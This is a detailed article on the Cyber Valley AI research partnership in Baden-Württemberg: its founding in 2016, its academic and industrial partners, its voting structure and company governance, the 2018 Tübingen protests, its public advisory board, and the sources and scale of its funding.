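# The founding, partners and governance of Cyber Valley in Baden-Württemberg

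## How Cyber Valley was founded and who its partners are

Cyber Valley is a partnership for research in artificial intelligence (AI) and robotics in and around Stuttgart and Tübingen, in the south-western German state of Baden-Württemberg. The state, the Max Planck Society, the Universities of Stuttgart and Tübingen and several companies, mostly from the car industry, launched it on 15 December 2016.

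The name Cyber Valley is used for a consortium, an Innovation Campus and a company. The consortium is the partnership of the state of Baden-Württemberg, the Max Planck Society, universities and companies formed in 2016, and it has its own voting bodies. The Innovation Campus is the state's name for the publicly funded research side, made up of universities and research institutes. Cyber Valley GmbH is a limited company that the state and the Max Planck Society founded in December 2021 to run the networks, events and public outreach.

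Official usage is less consistent than this. In its standard self-description, Cyber Valley (2025) listed three parts, the Innovation Campus, the company and a "Community", and its website uses the same division, which leaves out the consortium. But according to Cyber Valley's anniversary article *2016* (2026), the consortium itself "became the first Innovation Campus in Baden-Württemberg". This confusion affects membership records. In 2024, for instance, the state announced a new member of the Innovation Campus, and Cyber Valley now lists that member as having joined the consortium.

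### Why the initiative came from the Max Planck Society

The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems (MPI-IS) became the scientific core of Cyber Valley. It is one of 84 institutes that the Max Planck Society runs for basic research outside the universities. The society founded MPI-IS on 18 March 2011, with sites in Stuttgart and Tübingen. The institute's scientists study systems that perceive, act and learn, from robots a few nanometres across to the software that lets humanoid robots deal with their surroundings.

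The plan for a large centre of AI research in the two cities is older than the institute. In *Verkübelt und verkabelt*, Thiemeyer and Schaffarczik (2023), who study culture at the University of Tübingen and have followed the growth of AI research in the town, trace the plan to the Max Planck Society in about 2008. Tübingen suited the purpose because it already had a cluster of biology and neuroscience research, including two other Max Planck institutes and several university institutes. Researchers who hoped to imitate the brain's neural networks in machines would be close to those who studied real ones.

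Many of Tübingen's present professors of machine learning began their careers at MPI-IS, and former students helped to make the first contacts with Bosch and, later, Amazon. According to Thiemeyer and Schaffarczik, the idea of a research alliance across the region also developed at the institute. So by 2016 the Max Planck Society had the scientists and some of the industrial contacts for such an alliance, but it still needed the universities for professorships and the state for most of the money.

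The state had its own economic and scientific reasons for backing Cyber Valley. The Staatsministerium Baden-Württemberg, the minister-president's office, issued a press release for the launch, *Cyber Valley* (2016). It compared the arrival of self-learning machines to the greatest upheavals in modern history and presented Cyber Valley as a way for Baden-Württemberg, and Germany as a whole, to help shape that change. Winfried Kretschmann, who headed the state government as minister-president, wanted "not only to build the best machines but also the cleverest machines", according to the English version of the announcement, the Max Planck Society's *Go-ahead for Cyber Valley*. The state's economy depends to a large extent on cars and engineering, and Thiemeyer and Schaffarczik interpret the policy as an attempt to rebuild the car industry and the state's smaller firms so that they stay competitive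 and people keep their standard of living. Theresia Bauer, then the science minister, argued that the two universities' research strengths covered the interface between humans and machines, and that with MPI-IS they had an excellent chance "to light a beacon for science".

The companies' hopes are harder to establish, because the state quoted only one company head at the launch. Volkmar Denner, then chief executive of the car-parts supplier Bosch, spoke more about people than products, saying the partners would make the region attractive to highly qualified young researchers and to founders. Martin Stratmann, then president of the Max Planck Society, similarly spoke of "a magnet and a talent factory for the best junior scientists", but he also wanted room for discussion with the public. The two professorships that companies offered to endow are a further clue. In its background paper for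 the launch, Cyber Valley announced a Bosch chair in Tübingen for machine learning, especially deep learning, in which layered networks of simple computing units learn from examples. Daimler, the maker of Mercedes cars, chose entrepreneurship in the digital transformation for its chair in Stuttgart.

A project that began in 2018 shows more concretely what a supplier could gain. IAV, a Berlin company that does development work for carmakers, shared a doctoral student, Alexander von Rohr, with a research group at MPI-IS in Stuttgart. Von Rohr wanted to make engine controllers learn from the running engine's data, so that engineers would have less tuning to do by hand. IAV offered its engine test benches and set the engine's operating limits, since a controller that reacts too strongly can wreck the engine. But the group's leader, Sebastian Trimpe, had already worked with IAV's engineers, so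 Cyber Valley extended an existing contact in this case.

Several people from Cyber Valley's early days described their motives in its 2026 anniversary article, a format that does little to encourage self-criticism. Bernhard Schölkopf, a director at MPI-IS, said that launching in 2016 "gave us a head start". Bauer remembered hoping that concentrating research, young talent and responsible innovation in one place would attract others and bring rapid growth. Peter Middendorf, rector of the University of Stuttgart, stressed robotics. Michael Black, another director at MPI-IS, said the aim had been to create a new high-growth economy around AI, adding that "These start-ups were always the goal".

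Black's memory only partly matches the papers of 2016. The partners said they wanted to do for AI what Stanford University had done for digital technology in Silicon Valley because, they said, the path from basic research to a product is often very short in this field. But nearly all of their definite commitments were for research posts, training and a building, and of these only the Daimler chair dealt with entrepreneurship.

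### The launch and its promises

The partners held the launch in the Neues Schloss, a former royal palace in central Stuttgart. Kretschmann, Bauer and Stratmann led it, and Schölkopf, Frank Allgöwer of the University of Stuttgart and Bernd Engler of the University of Tübingen attended. A letter of intent, which usually precedes a contract, was signed at the event, according to a photograph caption in Innovators Magazine's *Cyber Valley a potential game-changer for AI* (2016).

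Taken together, the state, the Max Planck Society and Cyber Valley promised the following:

- Research groups: nine to begin with and five more later. Of the first nine, five would work at MPI-IS with money from the core partners and four at the universities with money from foundations.
- Ten professorships: each university would provide two as a bridge to MPI-IS, the state would pay for two more at each, and companies would endow the remaining two.
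- Up to 100 doctoral students, over six years.
- A joint graduate school of MPI-IS and the two universities, from the summer of 2017.
- A new building as the physical centre of Cyber Valley, in a second phase and with special funding from the state.
- A platform for founders, to turn research into marketable products.
- More than 50 million euros from the state "in the coming years".

The partners' figures differed. In its release, the state announced ten professorships and "up to 100" doctoral students, while the background paper lists "up to ten" professorships and 100 doctoral students. The state also left out the five later research groups.

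The research groups' topics were not yet known, because the partners planned to follow the Max Planck Society's custom of choosing group leaders for their scientific quality and letting them bring their own topics. A company that paid for a group was therefore not commissioning specific research.

### The partners by date

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| 15 December 2016 | Launch by the state, the Max Planck Society with MPI-IS, and the Universities of Stuttgart and Tübingen, with BMW, Bosch, Daimler, Facebook, Porsche and ZF Friedrichshafen |
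| Early 2017 | IAV joins |
| By October 2017 | Facebook disappears from the list of partners |
| October 2017 | Amazon announces that it will join |
| November 2019 | The Fraunhofer-Gesellschaft joins |
| June 2024 | The Karlsruhe Institute of Technology joins; the ELLIS Institute Tübingen opens and becomes a partner |

Facebook took part in the launch. The state, the Max Planck Society and Cyber Valley's 2016 background paper all named it, and the original announcement, which includes Facebook, was still on Cyber Valley's website in July 2026. Ten months after the launch, when Amazon came in, the Max Planck Society's *Amazon wants to join Cyber Valley* listed the other industrial partners as "companies such as BMW, Bosch, Daimler, IAV, Porsche and ZF Friedrichshafen", without Facebook. A list that begins with "such as" may be incomplete, so the omission alone would prove little. But Cyber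 Valley also reissued its background paper with seven companies instead of six, adding Amazon and IAV and removing Facebook.

The sources contain no date or reason for Facebook's departure. It may have withdrawn, or it may never have signed a contract after the letter of intent. Either would explain the lack of an announcement, and no evidence in the record favours one over the other.

IAV's entry is easier to date. *Neues Kooperationsprojekt zw. IAV und MPI-IS*, Cyber Valley's article about the engine project, says the company joined at the beginning of 2017, a few weeks or months after the launch. In the same article, Nick Weinhold, an IAV manager, says he is glad that IAV is a "founding member".

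Amazon joined later still, in October 2017 according to Cyber Valley's chronology of its first five years, though the Max Planck Society wrote at the time that the company "intends to participate". Amazon was to contribute as much as the other industrial partners, and it planned a research centre next to MPI-IS in Tübingen. According to Thiemeyer and Schaffarczik, the alliance wanted a large American technology company for the visibility, technical infrastructure and know-how it would bring, and above all because its presence would signal the importance of a young research alliance. Facebook had presumably been meant to fill this role. If so, Amazon took its place, though no one involved seems to have described it that way in public.

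Within three years the official history had changed. A September 2020 release, distributed by the science news service idw, lists Amazon and IAV among the "founding partners" and omits Facebook. The state's science ministry, the Ministerium für Wissenschaft, Forschung und Kunst Baden-Württemberg, used the same list in *Cyber Valley* in June 2024. Cyber Valley's 2026 anniversary article places both companies in the consortium "at its founding". That is wrong as a description of December 2016, and it contradicts Cyber Valley's own chronology. A charitable reading is that "founding partner" has become a title for companies that joined while the consortium was still taking shape. That would easily cover IAV, but Amazon only loosely.

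The research partners joined more slowly. The Fraunhofer-Gesellschaft, an applied research organisation, joined in November 2019 through the AI Progress Center "Learning Systems and Cognitive Robotics", a new centre it set up with the state. Two Fraunhofer institutes in Stuttgart take part in the centre, which helps small and medium-sized companies use AI. This linked Cyber Valley to firms far smaller than the carmakers at the launch. Fraunhofer's status differed from that of the original members, at least at first, and it appears in the 2020 release as an "associated partner".

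The Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (KIT) is both a university and a national research centre. The background paper of December 2016 listed it as interested in a partnership, together with the chip designer NVIDIA and the machine-tool maker Trumpf, but KIT did not join until seven and a half years later. Petra Olschowski, Bauer's successor as science minister, announced that it was joining in Tübingen on 21 June 2024. She expected KIT to strengthen the Innovation Campus as it entered a second phase, with robotics and health among its main subjects. KIT was the first university partner from outside Stuttgart and Tübingen. NVIDIA and Trumpf do not appear in any of the later lists of partners.

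On the same day, Olschowski opened the ELLIS Institute Tübingen, the first ELLIS institute. ELLIS, the European Laboratory for Learning and Intelligent Systems, is a network of machine-learning researchers that grew out of an April 2018 call by scientists from several countries. The institute brought in fewer newcomers than KIT did, since its scientific director, Schölkopf, also directs a department at MPI-IS.

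Foundations have also supported Cyber Valley without being partners in the consortium. In 2016 the state said only that a group of foundations from Baden-Württemberg would pay for some of the research groups. The ministry later named four that had supported Cyber Valley since its founding: the Carl-Zeiss-Stiftung, the Christian Bürkert Stiftung, the Gips-Schüle-Stiftung and the Vector Stiftung. A fifth, the Hector Stiftung II, supports the ELLIS Institute.

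As of August 2026, Cyber Valley listed as its academic partners the Universities of Stuttgart and Tübingen, MPI-IS, the Fraunhofer-Gesellschaft, KIT and the ELLIS Institute Tübingen, with funding from the state. The companies were Amazon, BMW, Bosch, IAV, Mercedes-Benz (the former Daimler), Porsche and ZF Friedrichshafen, and the four foundations had not changed. Cyber Valley's website also has a page that calls the energy company EnBW a "Partner", but the page does not specify what kind, and EnBW is not on the list of companies.

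The seven companies and four foundations match the ministry's list of June 2024, so there is no sign that any of them left in 2025 or 2026. However, a list of "founding partners" is weak evidence that they all stayed, and Facebook left without an announcement. The lists show that no company has joined since Amazon in 2017.

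## Who decides: the consortium's boards, the company and the advisory board

The companies that pay into the consortium share one third of the votes in its highest body, the Plenary Assembly, and own no part of Cyber Valley GmbH. Even so, critics in Tübingen have argued since 2018 that industry has too much influence over public research. The partners responded in part by setting up a board of outside advisers.

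### The consortium's voting thirds

The Plenary Assembly decides basic questions and matters of strategy. According to Cyber Valley, three groups hold equal shares of the votes, and the partners nominate the people who cast them:

| Group | Votes | Representatives on Cyber Valley's web page |
|---|---|---|
| The state with the Universities of Stuttgart and Tübingen | One third | Two from each university; no name for the science ministry's seat |
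| Max Planck Society | One third | Four scientists from MPI-IS |
| Industry core partners | One third | One from each of the seven companies; no name for Mercedes-Benz's seat |

Votes do not depend on how many people attend, so seven company representatives have no more voting power than four scientists from MPI-IS.

The Assembly elects the Executive Board, which handles current business such as joint scientific interests, cooperation between the partners and daily operations. One of its three members represents the Max Planck Society, one the state and the universities together, and one the companies. Cyber Valley's description of the board does not name the members.

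If both bodies decide by simple majority, any two of the three groups can pass a proposal, but none can do so alone. The state's group and the Max Planck Society could therefore outvote the companies by two thirds to one third in the Assembly and by two to one on the Executive Board. Since the whole Assembly elects the board, they could even choose its industry representative, unless the companies have the right to name their own.

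This assumes that each group votes as a block. That is least certain for the state's group, because it combines a ministry with two universities. Cyber Valley has not said how the partners divide the votes within a group. If the ministry and the two universities each held one ninth of all votes and could vote separately, the companies and both universities would outvote the ministry and the Max Planck Society by five ninths to four. With only one university on their side, the companies would lose by the same margin.

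It has not published a majority rule or a veto either. A requirement of at least two thirds would change little, since the two public groups have exactly that share. A three-quarters requirement, or a veto for each group, would let the companies block any decision. The voting rules should be in the partners' cooperation agreement, which does not appear to be public. In a state parliament inquiry in April 2025, the Christian Democrat Matthias Miller asked the government nine questions about Cyber Valley, but none concerned voting. The public partners can therefore probably outvote industry, but this assumes that neither a three-quarters requirement nor a veto for each group applies.

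A table in the science ministry's reply to Miller, printed in the Landtag von Baden-Württemberg's *Beziehungen zwischen dem Cyber Valley und dem Landkreis Böblingen* (2025), gives some indication of the agreement's age. It lists the date on which each business partner joined. The dates for the seven core partners run from 5 July 2018 for Daimler to 14 December 2018 for ZF Friedrichshafen, long after the launch and well before the company existed. These may be the dates on which the companies signed the agreement, in which case the voting rules would have bound them only from the second half of 2018.

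### Cyber Valley GmbH

A state-funded office handled day-to-day work in the first years, until Cyber Valley GmbH succeeded it in December 2021. The company's managing director, Florian Mayer, had worked for the initiative from early on. In an interview for the anniversary series, Cyber Valley's *2021* (2026), he said the hardest part of the change was agreeing on a legal form and a governance structure. The partners considered an ordinary limited company (GmbH), a limited company with charitable status (gGmbH) and an association.

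Mayer did not explain why they settled on the GmbH, but the choice affects who has control. Members of an association normally vote, so the universities and the companies could all have joined one on similar terms. In a GmbH, the votes usually go with the shares. The state holds 51% of the shares and the Max Planck Society 49%, according to the company's sustainability report, Cyber Valley (2023), and the Cyber Valley (2024) report. The two universities and the industrial partners hold none.

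Under German law, shareholders of a GmbH normally decide by simple majority but need three quarters of the votes to change the articles of association. Unless this company's articles provide otherwise, the state can outvote the Max Planck Society on ordinary matters, but the society can block any change to the articles.

The supervisory board, which monitors and supports the management, is more evenly balanced. The two shareholders appoint and dismiss its six members. Cyber Valley lists three from the state government:

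- Petra Olschowski, the science minister, who chairs the board
- Danyal Bayaz, the finance minister
- Natalia Jaekel, a senior official in the minister-president's office

The other three come from the Max Planck Society: its vice-president Claudia Felser and two directors at MPI-IS, Bernhard Schölkopf and Christof Keplinger. Cyber Valley's older list has Michael Black in Keplinger's seat. How the board resolves a tie between the two sides is not public.

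The two ministers kept their posts when the government changed in 2026. On 13 May the state parliament elected Cem Özdemir as minister-president, and the same day Özdemir reappointed Olschowski to science and Bayaz to finance, as the Landtag von Baden-Württemberg's *Plenarprotokoll 18 / 3* (2026) records. Jaekel is an official and so is not in the list of ministers, which leaves the company's website as the only evidence that Jaekel still has the seat. Rebecca C. Reisch was Cyber Valley's managing director when the state announced the festivities of June 2024, and Mayer had the post by June 2026, but the date of the change is unclear.

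The company is a small, state-funded service provider and does no research. In October 2024 it had 16 permanent employees and five student assistants or part-time helpers. They work in three departments: management and science, communication and society, and innovation and business. The company is easier to follow from outside than the consortium because it has its own entry in the finance ministry's survey of state holdings, *Beteiligungsbericht 2025 des Landes Baden-Württemberg* (2025).

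### What remains of the older boards

The company formally replaced only the office and left the Plenary Assembly and the Executive Board in place, but new business partners now join through the company. The ministry told Miller that the Innovation Campus concludes no partnerships of its own, whereas Cyber Valley GmbH concludes them independently. In April 2025, 94 start-ups and 32 other organisations were affiliated with the company. Seven of the 32 were the core partners. The other 25, which include firms, business associations and a federal innovation agency, had all joined since July 2023, and none appears among the Assembly's voting members.

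EnBW, one of the 25, has been a partner of the company since July 2024, which explains its unclear status on Cyber Valley's website. A firm that wants contact with Cyber Valley no longer has to join the consortium, though it gets no vote if it doesn't. This may help explain why no new industrial members have joined since 2017.

It is uncertain whether the Assembly and the Executive Board still meet. Cyber Valley's description of them is undated. Someone must have revised it after the company was founded, because it uses the name Mercedes-Benz Group, while the state still wrote Daimler in December 2021. But it omits KIT, which has taken part since 2025, according to the ministry, so the page may be old or KIT may have no vote. It also omits Fraunhofer, which fits Fraunhofer's earlier status as an associated partner.

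Some signs suggest that the consortium is still active. In May 2025 the ministry counted the founding companies as part of the Innovation Campus, and in November 2026 the website still had a section on the Research Fund, which the companies finance. But no dated resolution or minutes of either body seem to be public, and a minister announced KIT's entry, although that seems to be the kind of question the Assembly exists to decide. The boards probably still exist in law, but it is unclear how much they decide. The decisions visible from outside come from the ministry and the company.

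### The protest of 2018 and the partners' replies

Opponents in Tübingen formed the Bündnis gegen das Cyber Valley (Alliance against Cyber Valley) in the summer of 2018. In the call to its first rally, reprinted in the left-wing newspaper Junge Welt (*Dokumentiert*, 2018), the alliance complained that the partners had set up Cyber Valley without any public discussion and were tying politics, science and industry closely together. Christoph Marischka, a political scientist who works with an anti-militarist group, and Dominik Wetzel, a journalist, published the critics' own account in early 2020. Their paper, *Die Produktionsbedingungen Künstlicher Intelligenz*, dates the first rally to 6 July. Soon afterwards, opponents interrupted an event where Schölkopf and Tübingen's mayor, Boris Palmer, were presenting the project, objecting that no critic was on the podium.

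At the end of November, students occupied a lecture hall in the Kupferbau, a university building. Accounts differ on how long they stayed. Cyber Valley's anniversary article about the protest, *2018* (2026), dates the end of the occupation to the beginning of December, while Marischka and Wetzel describe lectures in the hall until shortly before Christmas. The students also disrupted the rector's re-election and planted trees on the land meant for Amazon's research centre. The university's leaders then agreed to a public debate, in which the rector and two computer science professors argued with members of the alliance before a packed hall.

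Thiemeyer and Schaffarczik cite a list of demands that the occupiers posted on 1 December 2018. It called for a real share in the university's decisions, better basic funding, openness about externally funded research, and a strong civil clause, a university rule that commits research to peaceful purposes. People outside the university also worried about rents. Despite this list, Regina Ammicht Quinn, an ethicist at the university who became spokesperson of the Public Advisory Board, recalled in 2026 that in her view the protesters had made no concrete demands. She remembered their main slogan as "Amazon not in Tübingen!"

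The partners could respond to concerns about company influence by pointing to the principle that group leaders bring their own topics. Philipp Hennig, professor of machine learning in Tübingen, recalled that colleagues spoke in public, often to hostile audiences, and explained details of research funding that people had misunderstood. He also conceded part of the critics' case when he wrote about the townspeople's ignorance of the new campus: "We had never made an effort to tell them."

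Marischka and Wetzel also argue that a research campus of this kind mainly creates good conditions for venture capital. In their view, its planners bring together scientists, data and money and expect profitable inventions to follow, without asking what those inventions should be for. Dividing the votes into thirds does not resolve this, because a public majority is a weak safeguard if the state and the Max Planck Society want the same thing as the companies. The record partly supports Marischka and Wetzel's argument, since fast transfer from research to business was an official aim from the start. The groups also overlap in their people. They describe Schölkopf, who represents the Max Planck Society in the Assembly, as an Amazon Scholar, the company's name for academics who also work for it. There is no evidence that this tie affected a vote, but it shows that the thirds are not fully separate.

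The replies about military research were firmer. IMI (2020), a study by Marischka's group, quotes the university's assurance that there was no arms research in Cyber Valley, the universities or the Max Planck institutes, and that the civil clause and the Max Planck Society's rules were enough to rule it out. Tamara Almeyda, then Cyber Valley's coordinator, also said it did no military research. These statements concern the purpose of the research, but the critics also worried that armies or police could use the results of civilian work, for example in surveillance, and a civil clause offers little protection once results are published.

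The town council, rather than the consortium's boards, ultimately decided on Amazon's arrival because the company wanted to buy municipal land. In a debate about a separate sale to Bosch in October 2019, the council's Left group proposed leasing the land instead and attaching conditions, including the civil clause and collective wage agreements. Palmer replied that this would end the plan immediately. On 14 November 2019, the council approved the sale to Amazon after activists who had loudly interrupted the meeting had to leave the room. Many councillors distrusted Amazon but hoped for jobs, according to Thiemeyer and Schaffarczik. Marischka and Wetzel recall that the majority also argued that only Amazon could give Cyber Valley the international appeal it needed. The protests then largely died down, partly because of the pandemic, and Amazon's centre opened in February 2023.

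Thiemeyer and Schaffarczik judge that the active protesters, though a fairly small group, changed how Cyber Valley worked. The clearest institutional result was the Public Advisory Board.

### The Public Advisory Board

The partners set up the Public Advisory Board in 2019. A council group that had doubts about Amazon helped initiate it. The science minister appoints the members, who come from several disciplines. Town councillors also sat on the board, according to a draft speech by Susanne Aschhoff, a Green member of the state parliament, for a debate in December 2021 (Aschhoff 2021, *Fünf Jahre Cyber Valley*).

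The appointment process limits the independence that Cyber Valley claims for its advisory board. The science minister appoints the members and also chairs the supervisory board of Cyber Valley GmbH, which they are supposed to advise. The minister's officials also represent the state in the Plenary Assembly.

The advisers' main task is to examine proposals for the Research Fund from researchers at the two universities and MPI-IS. According to Cyber Valley's *Public Advisory Board*, they are to consider the possible social consequences of the planned work and the applicants' unstated assumptions. They also help young researchers prepare proposals. If research interests and social responsibility conflict, the advisers mediate, but the researchers remain responsible.

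Their opinion is not binding. According to the description of their task, they have neither "the mandate" nor "the authority" to prevent research, and usually have no interest in doing so. Ammicht Quinn similarly said that the board did not see itself as a moral control body. She saw its role more as showing that digital research needs other disciplines.

Some official and semi-official descriptions make the board sound more powerful. The Staatsministerium Baden-Württemberg's fifth-anniversary release, *Cyber Valley wird fünf Jahre alt* (2021), says that an independent board assesses research projects on ethical and social grounds, without mentioning that this applied only to the Research Fund. The Weltethos-Institut's *Ethics in Cyber Valley* says the board takes part in both the evaluation and the "selection" of projects. The institute's director, Ulrich Hemel, was the board's deputy spokesperson,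 so this claim deserves some weight. But taking part in selection could mean having only an advisory vote, and no published account explains how much the advisers' view counts when the grants are awarded.

The advisory board addresses the 2018 objection to company influence more than it does the others. Companies finance the Research Fund, which supports projects at public institutions, and the board's outside members can at least question a project before it begins. They can also raise possible military use as a social consequence. But they do not review endowed professorships or projects with other funding. Thiemeyer and Schaffarczik note that the board was to have no insight into the companies' own research, which includes Amazon's work at its Tübingen centre. Rents and land sales are matters for the town. The occupiers had also asked to take part in decisions instead of merely being informed,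 and an advisory board appointed by a minister does not give them that role.

There is a larger gap in transparency because individual professors and university institutes can make their own agreements with companies. In 2025 the ministry wrote in the Landtag von Baden-Württemberg paper that it did not know of these agreements because nobody systematically reports them to it. The advisory board would see such an agreement only if it involved a proposal to the Research Fund. The board's budget is also modest. The state approved 170,000 euros for the six years from 2019 to 2024, less than 30,000 euros a year.

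The board is still active. According to Cyber Valley (2026), it is due to co-host a public evening in Stuttgart on 15 December 2026, the tenth anniversary of the launch, on topics including who decides how AI and robotics are used. Cyber Valley now regularly responds to its critics with such discussions, along with exhibitions and a citizens' assembly on AI.

It is not known whether the board's reviews have ever altered research. Neither its mission statement nor Ammicht Quinn's recollections mention a project that it changed or stopped. Applicants may have revised proposals after talking with the advisers, which is how the board is meant to work, but such changes would leave no public trace.

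## Who pays, what the money buys, and the link to Germany's AI strategy

The state of Baden-Württemberg pays for most of Cyber Valley. By the end of 2024 it had committed about 433 million euros, including 300 million for buildings. A foundation is providing the largest private sum, 100 million euros, and the companies in the consortium each promised 1.25 million for research groups. The federal government contributes mainly through the Tübingen AI Center, a joint centre of the University of Tübingen and MPI-IS.

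| Payer | Sum in euros | Purpose | Date or period |
|---|---|---|---|
| State of Baden-Württemberg | About 433 million | Buildings, research, doctoral training, administration | Funding begun by 31 December 2024, some of it running to 2033 |
| Each industry core partner | 1.25 million | Research groups | "Over the coming years", as of October 2017 |
| Amazon, in addition | 420,000 a year | Doctoral and postdoctoral research at MPI-IS | Announced in October 2017 |
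| Hector Foundation | 100 million | ELLIS Institute Tübingen | Ten years, agreed in January 2022 |
| Federal government | Just under 10 million a year | Tübingen AI Center | Since 2022 |

### How the state's 50 million became 433 million

At the launch in December 2016, the Staatsministerium Baden-Württemberg announced more than 50 million euros for Cyber Valley. Seven months later, according to the Landtag von Baden-Württemberg's *Daheim im Innovationsland* (2017), the science ministry told the state parliament that the total was about 100 million. This included 41 million towards a new MPI-IS building in Tübingen, which opened that same month. The remaining 59 million or so is close to the original figure, so the doubling probably resulted more from what the ministry counted than from any new decision.

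Later increases were real. In June 2024 the science ministry put the state's support at more than 370 million euros, and in May 2025 it gave parliament the total of 433 million, with a list of what the money was for. The 2024 figure came without a breakdown, so the difference of roughly 60 million cannot be traced to particular items. The list in the Landtag von Baden-Württemberg paper can be grouped as follows:

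| Purpose | Million euros | Period or start |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber Valley 1, 2 and 3, new buildings in Tübingen | 213 | From 2020 and 2023 |
| MPI-IS buildings in Tübingen and Stuttgart | 64 | From 2017 and 2019 |
| Purchase of the TTR2 building | 23 | 2021 |
| Tübingen AI Center | 30 | 2022–2024 |
| ELLIS Institute and ELLIS network | 27 | 2019–2032 |
| Professorships | 19 | 2018–2033 |
| Fraunhofer's AI Progress Center | 19 | 2019–2025 |
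| Additional research groups | 12 | 2018–2030 |
| Cyber Valley GmbH and the office before it | 10 | 2017–2024 |
| IMPRS-IS, the joint doctoral programme | 5.3 | 2018–2029 |
| Other programmes and the Public Advisory Board | 10.9 | 2019–2027 |

The 433 million covers measures that the state had approved and begun to fund by the end of 2024. This is more than the state had paid out by then, because some payments continue into the 2030s. The total leaves out the universities' basic funding, which pays for most of their professors, so it is less than the public money behind research under the Cyber Valley name. All these figures come from the ministry, and the state's audit office does not seem to have published a report on Cyber Valley.

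Around Cyber Valley's fifth anniversary in December 2021, the state government approved "up to" 180 million euros for Tübingen, another figure that often comes up. According to Cyber Valley, the money was for two additional buildings and the purchase of an existing one. These appear to be Cyber Valley 2, Cyber Valley 3 and TTR2, which together cost 159 million euros in the ministry's list. Adding the 180 million to the 433 million would therefore count the same buildings twice. Theresia Bauer, then the science minister, justified the expense by saying that Cyber Valley was already "overflowing" and that young researchers would otherwise run out of working space after the following year.

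The decision to build Cyber Valley 1 was separate and earlier. Construction began in January 2022, and the partners expected researchers to move in from the end of 2024, but the finance minister, Danyal Bayaz, did not open the building until 14 November 2025. It has 6,400 square metres of offices, laboratories, lecture halls and exhibition space, and cost the state about 77.2 million euros, as Cyber Valley (2025) reported. The tenants are Cyber Valley GmbH, MPI-IS and two parts of the University of Tübingen, the AI Center and a research cluster for machine learning. With this building the state kept its 2016 promise of a physical centre, almost nine years after the launch. A separate start-up campus is planned for the same science park, and a jury chose its architects in July 2026, according to Cyber Valley (2026).

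Seven tenths of the money goes into buildings, which leaves about 133 million euros for everything else. The headline total is therefore a poor guide to how much research the state has paid for.

### What the companies pay

When Amazon announced in October 2017 that it would join, the Max Planck Society wrote that it would contribute 1.25 million euros to setting up research groups, as the other industrial partners would. For the seven present companies this makes:

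7 × 1.25 million = 8.75 million euros

That is a little over 2% of the 370 million the state reported in June 2024, and almost exactly 2% of the later figure of 433 million. For comparison, the companies have a third of the votes in the Plenary Assembly.

The comparison is rough, and in several ways it understates the companies' share. Their pledge dates from 2017, while the state's total includes funding decided in later years. The 8.75 million leaves out the two professorships that companies offered to endow, any later payments, and the companies' own laboratories, such as the Tübingen campus on which Bosch planned to spend about 35 million. It is also unclear whether the 1.25 million includes the companies' money for the Research Fund.

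Most of the state's total is for buildings, which the companies never offered to pay for. The state lists about 12 million euros for additional research groups. If the companies paid what they promised, they provided around two fifths of the combined state and company money for research groups, not counting the foundations, which also paid for groups. The companies were small funders of Cyber Valley as a whole but probably important ones for its first research groups.

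Amazon's extra 420,000 euros a year took the form of Amazon Research Awards, which the Max Planck Society was to use for the work of doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers at MPI-IS. No end date was announced, but after three years the awards would have exceeded Amazon's contribution to the research groups. Michael Black, like Schölkopf, agreed to support Amazon's new research centre as an Amazon Scholar. Amazon therefore had a close relationship with MPI-IS that did not depend on its votes in the consortium.

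### What the foundations pay

The Hector Foundation is giving the ELLIS Institute in Tübingen 100 million euros, more than eleven times what the seven companies promised for research groups. Hans-Werner Hector, a co-founder of the software company SAP, signed the agreement on 27 January 2022. According to Cyber Valley's *Startschuss für das erste ELLIS-Institut in Tübingen* (2022), the foundation pays over ten years, and the state adds 25 million euros, the premises and the administration. The money is meant to attract sought-after researchers at every career stage through Hector Endowed ELLIS Fellowships and to give them as much freedom as possible.

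The state government told parliament in 2025 that its investments had had a clear leverage effect, but did not quantify it. The ELLIS Institute is the best evidence for this claim. The foundation made its commitment conditional on a state contribution and gave four euros for each of the state's 25 million. The ratio is less impressive when the premises are considered, because the state planned to house the institute in Cyber Valley 3, which costs 61 million euros, though other users will share that building.

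Much less is known about the other foundations' money. Under the 2016 plan, a group of them would pay for four research groups at the universities. The state's accounts fit this, listing 10.6 million euros for additional groups at MPI-IS but only 1.37 million for those at the two universities. A recent project gives some idea of the sums involved. At KIT, Peer Nowack is working with the Carl-Zeiss-Stiftung on an AI model of long-term changes in weather patterns, with an initial budget of five million euros until 2031.

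### Research groups, professorships and doctoral students

A research group in Cyber Valley is a small team led by an early-career scientist, who chooses its subject and has a budget for a limited number of years. This gives the scientist independence long before a professorship and limits how long the funder is committed.

| | Promised in 2016 | Later record |
|---|---|---|
| Research groups | Nine, then five more | Ten started work in 2018 |
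| Professorships | Ten | "More than ten" new ones from 2018 |
| Doctoral students | Up to 100 over six years | 217, plus about 30 associates, around the start of 2022 |

The ministry told parliament in July 2017 that there had been ten times as many applications as posts for leaders of the first groups. Ten groups began in 2018, one more than promised for the first phase.

The later figures are hard to interpret. Cyber Valley's chronology of its first five years lists "nearly 100 research groups and professorships", but this cannot mean 100 new teams. The ministry counts any scientist at the partner institutions who works on AI, machine learning or robotics as part of Cyber Valley, even if only for the length of a project. That would include a professor who had worked in Tübingen for decades. The ministry keeps no tally of the professorships, and these figures do not show whether the five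 groups of the second phase were set up as planned.

The groups now under the Cyber Valley name work on quite different subjects. Cyber Valley (2026) lists these among its recent news:

- Renate Sachse has led a group at MPI-IS in Stuttgart since January 2026. It builds simulations of how thin, flexible structures and soft robots deform.
- Maksym Andriushchenko's group at the ELLIS Institute studies AI safety, including ways to reduce the risks of general-purpose models. It has a grant of one million dollars from the funder Coefficient Giving.
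- André Biedenkapp at KIT works on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and reward. Biedenkapp wants such systems to cope better with situations they have not met before, and will receive about 1.2 million euros over three years from the Deutsche Forschungsgemeinschaft, Germany's main research funding body.

Andriushchenko's and Biedenkapp's grants come from outside the consortium, so Cyber Valley's list of successes partly reflects money its researchers won elsewhere. These grants may be a sign of quality, but they make it harder to tell what the partners' own payments achieved.

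Of the ten professorships promised in 2016, four were to come from the universities as bridges to MPI-IS, four from the state and two from companies. In 2025 the ministry confirmed that it had given extra money for four professorships, as promised. If the 19 million euros in its list is for these four alone, each receives about 300,000 euros a year until 2033, which presumably also covers staff and equipment. For the other six, the only evidence is the chronology's mention of "more than ten new professorships in the field of AI", which does not show who paid for them. The total suggests that the partners kept their word, but it is weaker evidence for these six than the ministry's reply is for the state's four.

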